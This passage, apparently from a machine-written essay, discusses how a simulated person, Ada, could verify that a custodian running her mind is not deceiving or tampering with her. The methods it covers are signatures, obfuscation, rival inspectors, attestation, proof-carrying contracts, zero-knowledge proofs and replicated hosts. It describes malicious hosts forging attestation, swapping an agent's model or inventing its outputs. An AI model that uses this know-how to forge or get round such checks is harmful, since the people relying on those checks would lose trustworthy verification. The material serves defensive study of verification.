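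0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 74%

Ada knows that the custodian has the means to deceive her. This gives her more reason for doubt than most people have, even though anyone could be dreaming or living in a simulation.

Cryptography weakens the second premise, because the custodian can't forge a signature without the private key. If Ada arrives knowing a friend's public key, and the friend signs a statement that the machine has passed inspection, the custodian can't have forged that statement. This isn't enough by itself, because a custodian that controls her mind can replace the public key in her memory with one of its own.

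Obfuscation removes that option by taking away the custodian's control of the computation. In a sealed home like Christiano's, the friend's public key and the check are both inside a program that the custodian can't read or usefully alter. A signed message that passes the check comes from the friend, but it may be old. If the custodian rewinds Ada to the moment before she asked her question, she may ask it again in the same words, and last year's answer will fit. She would need one of the outside counters to rule this out.

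However, all this works only if Ada really is sealed. An unsealed copy with the same memories would remember being sealed, carry out the same check and get whatever result the custodian chose. Ada can't find out from inside which of them she is. If her friends sealed her before the custodian had a readable copy, and the cryptography holds, there is no unsealed Ada for the custodian to deceive. An artificial agent that the custodian trained itself can't meet the first of these conditions.

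The first premise doesn't apply to an outside verifier, because the friend's information doesn't have to pass through the custodian. Ada could then be well protected without being able to know it, which for most purposes is better than believing she is protected when she isn't.

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, designed a system for this kind of outside check on today's AI agents. They assume that the host is malicious and may swap the agent's model, tamper with its inputs, or invent its outputs. They report that developers have already impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for money. In the system, a public document describes how the agent is set up and which kinds of proof must accompany its actions. A verifier can then confirm that an output came from the agent described. The proofs can come from secure hardware, cryptography, or a notary who confirms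 what an online service sent.

Grigor and colleagues distinguish this from full independence from the host, which they have not achieved. The host can still delay or suppress the agent's messages, or pass on only those that suit it. Ada's friend would know that Ada wrote each letter that arrived, but not how many had gone missing.

### Inspectors who distrust each other

Several inspectors with opposed interests would be harder for the custodian to deceive or bribe than a single friend. Each inspector could bring their own tools, compare the machine's measurement with a fingerprint they had calculated themselves, and examine the hardware for signs of tampering. If the custodian had a 20% chance of corrupting any one of five inspectors, and the chances were independent, it would corrupt all five about once in 3,000 attempts. But the chances may well not be independent if one AI system is dominant,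 since all five inspectors might rely on it for their income or their computers.

The inspectors also need a rule for disagreements. If a single objection can stop Ada from moving in, one honest inspector can protect her, but a malicious one can also keep her out. A majority vote prevents that, but then the custodian has to corrupt only three inspectors instead of all of them.

Examining a chip down to its circuits usually destroys it, so the inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose the custodian has 10,000 machines and has tampered with 100 of them. If the inspectors choose 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad machine. If the custodian has tampered only with Ada's machine, their chance is 3%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against mass surveillance but poor evidence against an attack on one resident. Each inspection of this size also uses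 up 3% of the machines.

People who distrust each other can also agree on software to mediate between them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes two parties who use attestation to confirm that an open program called the Airlock is running before they sign an agreement. An AI agent inside the Airlock can then take an action only if it supplies a proof that the action complies with the agreement, and the Airlock checks every proof. A custodian's requests to change anything about a resident could go through a similar gate, and its checks would not depend on the custodian's motives.

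Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host the Airlock, because the parties "check what runs, not who runs it". The attacks of the past two years make this less convincing when the host is also one of the parties. If the custodian can forge the attestation, the residents may be relying on an Airlock that isn't there. They would be safer if the gate ran on hardware that someone other than the custodian holds.

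### Checking before moving in

An inspection is most useful before Ada arrives. She still lives somewhere the custodian doesn't control, so the argument about false evidence doesn't yet apply to her, and she can take part in the inspection or choose who does. The machine contains no secrets yet, so the inspectors can take it apart. Once it holds residents, an inspector could be a danger too, because anyone who also controls the machine's software needs only brief physical access to defeat the processor's protection.

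Such a check could establish that the right kernel was installed, that the list of capabilities was the agreed one, and that the hardware looked as it should on that day. It doesn't cover what happens afterwards. The inspectors could stay on as guards, or seal the building and return at random times, but then Ada would depend on them for as long as she lives there. The check would take mostly time and skilled labour, and she might have to repeat it before each move to another machine.

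Residents created on the custodian's machines never have this opportunity. Someone else would have to inspect the machine for them before they existed, and they would have only the custodian's word that the inspection had happened.

### Proofs that a computation was done correctly

A succinct proof is a short piece of data showing that a computer ran a given program correctly. Checking it takes far less work than rerunning the program. Suppose F is the program that simulates Ada, and the custodian publishes fingerprints of her state this morning and her state tonight. With a succinct proof, it could convince her friend that running F on this morning's state, with the messages she received, produces tonight's state. A "zero-knowledge" version reveals nothing else, so the friend would not see her thoughts.

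This proof is stronger than attestation in one respect, because the friend doesn't have to trust the chip. If the custodian had altered Ada's memories at noon, it could not produce the proof without breaking the underlying cryptography, even with full control of the hardware.

Proving a computation as large as a mind's takes a lot of extra computation. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The run itself would probably take a second or less on similar hardware, so the proof multiplied the work by something like a thousand. Proving need not slow Ada down, since other machines can do it afterwards, but the custodian would need perhaps a thousand of them for each machine that ran her. The overhead has probably fallen since 2024.

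For agents that use a model over the internet, Grigor and colleagues found that notarised transcripts were more practical and typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary request. A transcript shows only what the service sent, not how it produced it, so the check still depends on the service being honest.

Another way to check a computation is to have several independent hosts run it and compare the results. This works as long as most of the hosts are honest, and with three hosts it takes only three times the computation, which would be well worth it for a payroll program. But checking Ada this way would mean giving two more hosts a copy of her, and if Bostrom and Shulman are right about duplicated minds, the check would create two more people's worth of experience every day.

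Succinct proofs don't hide Ada's state from the custodian, and they can't show that a computation happened only once. The proof of Ada's Tuesday would be just as valid if the custodian had secretly run her Tuesday a thousand times, or had copied her on Monday night and done something else with the copy.
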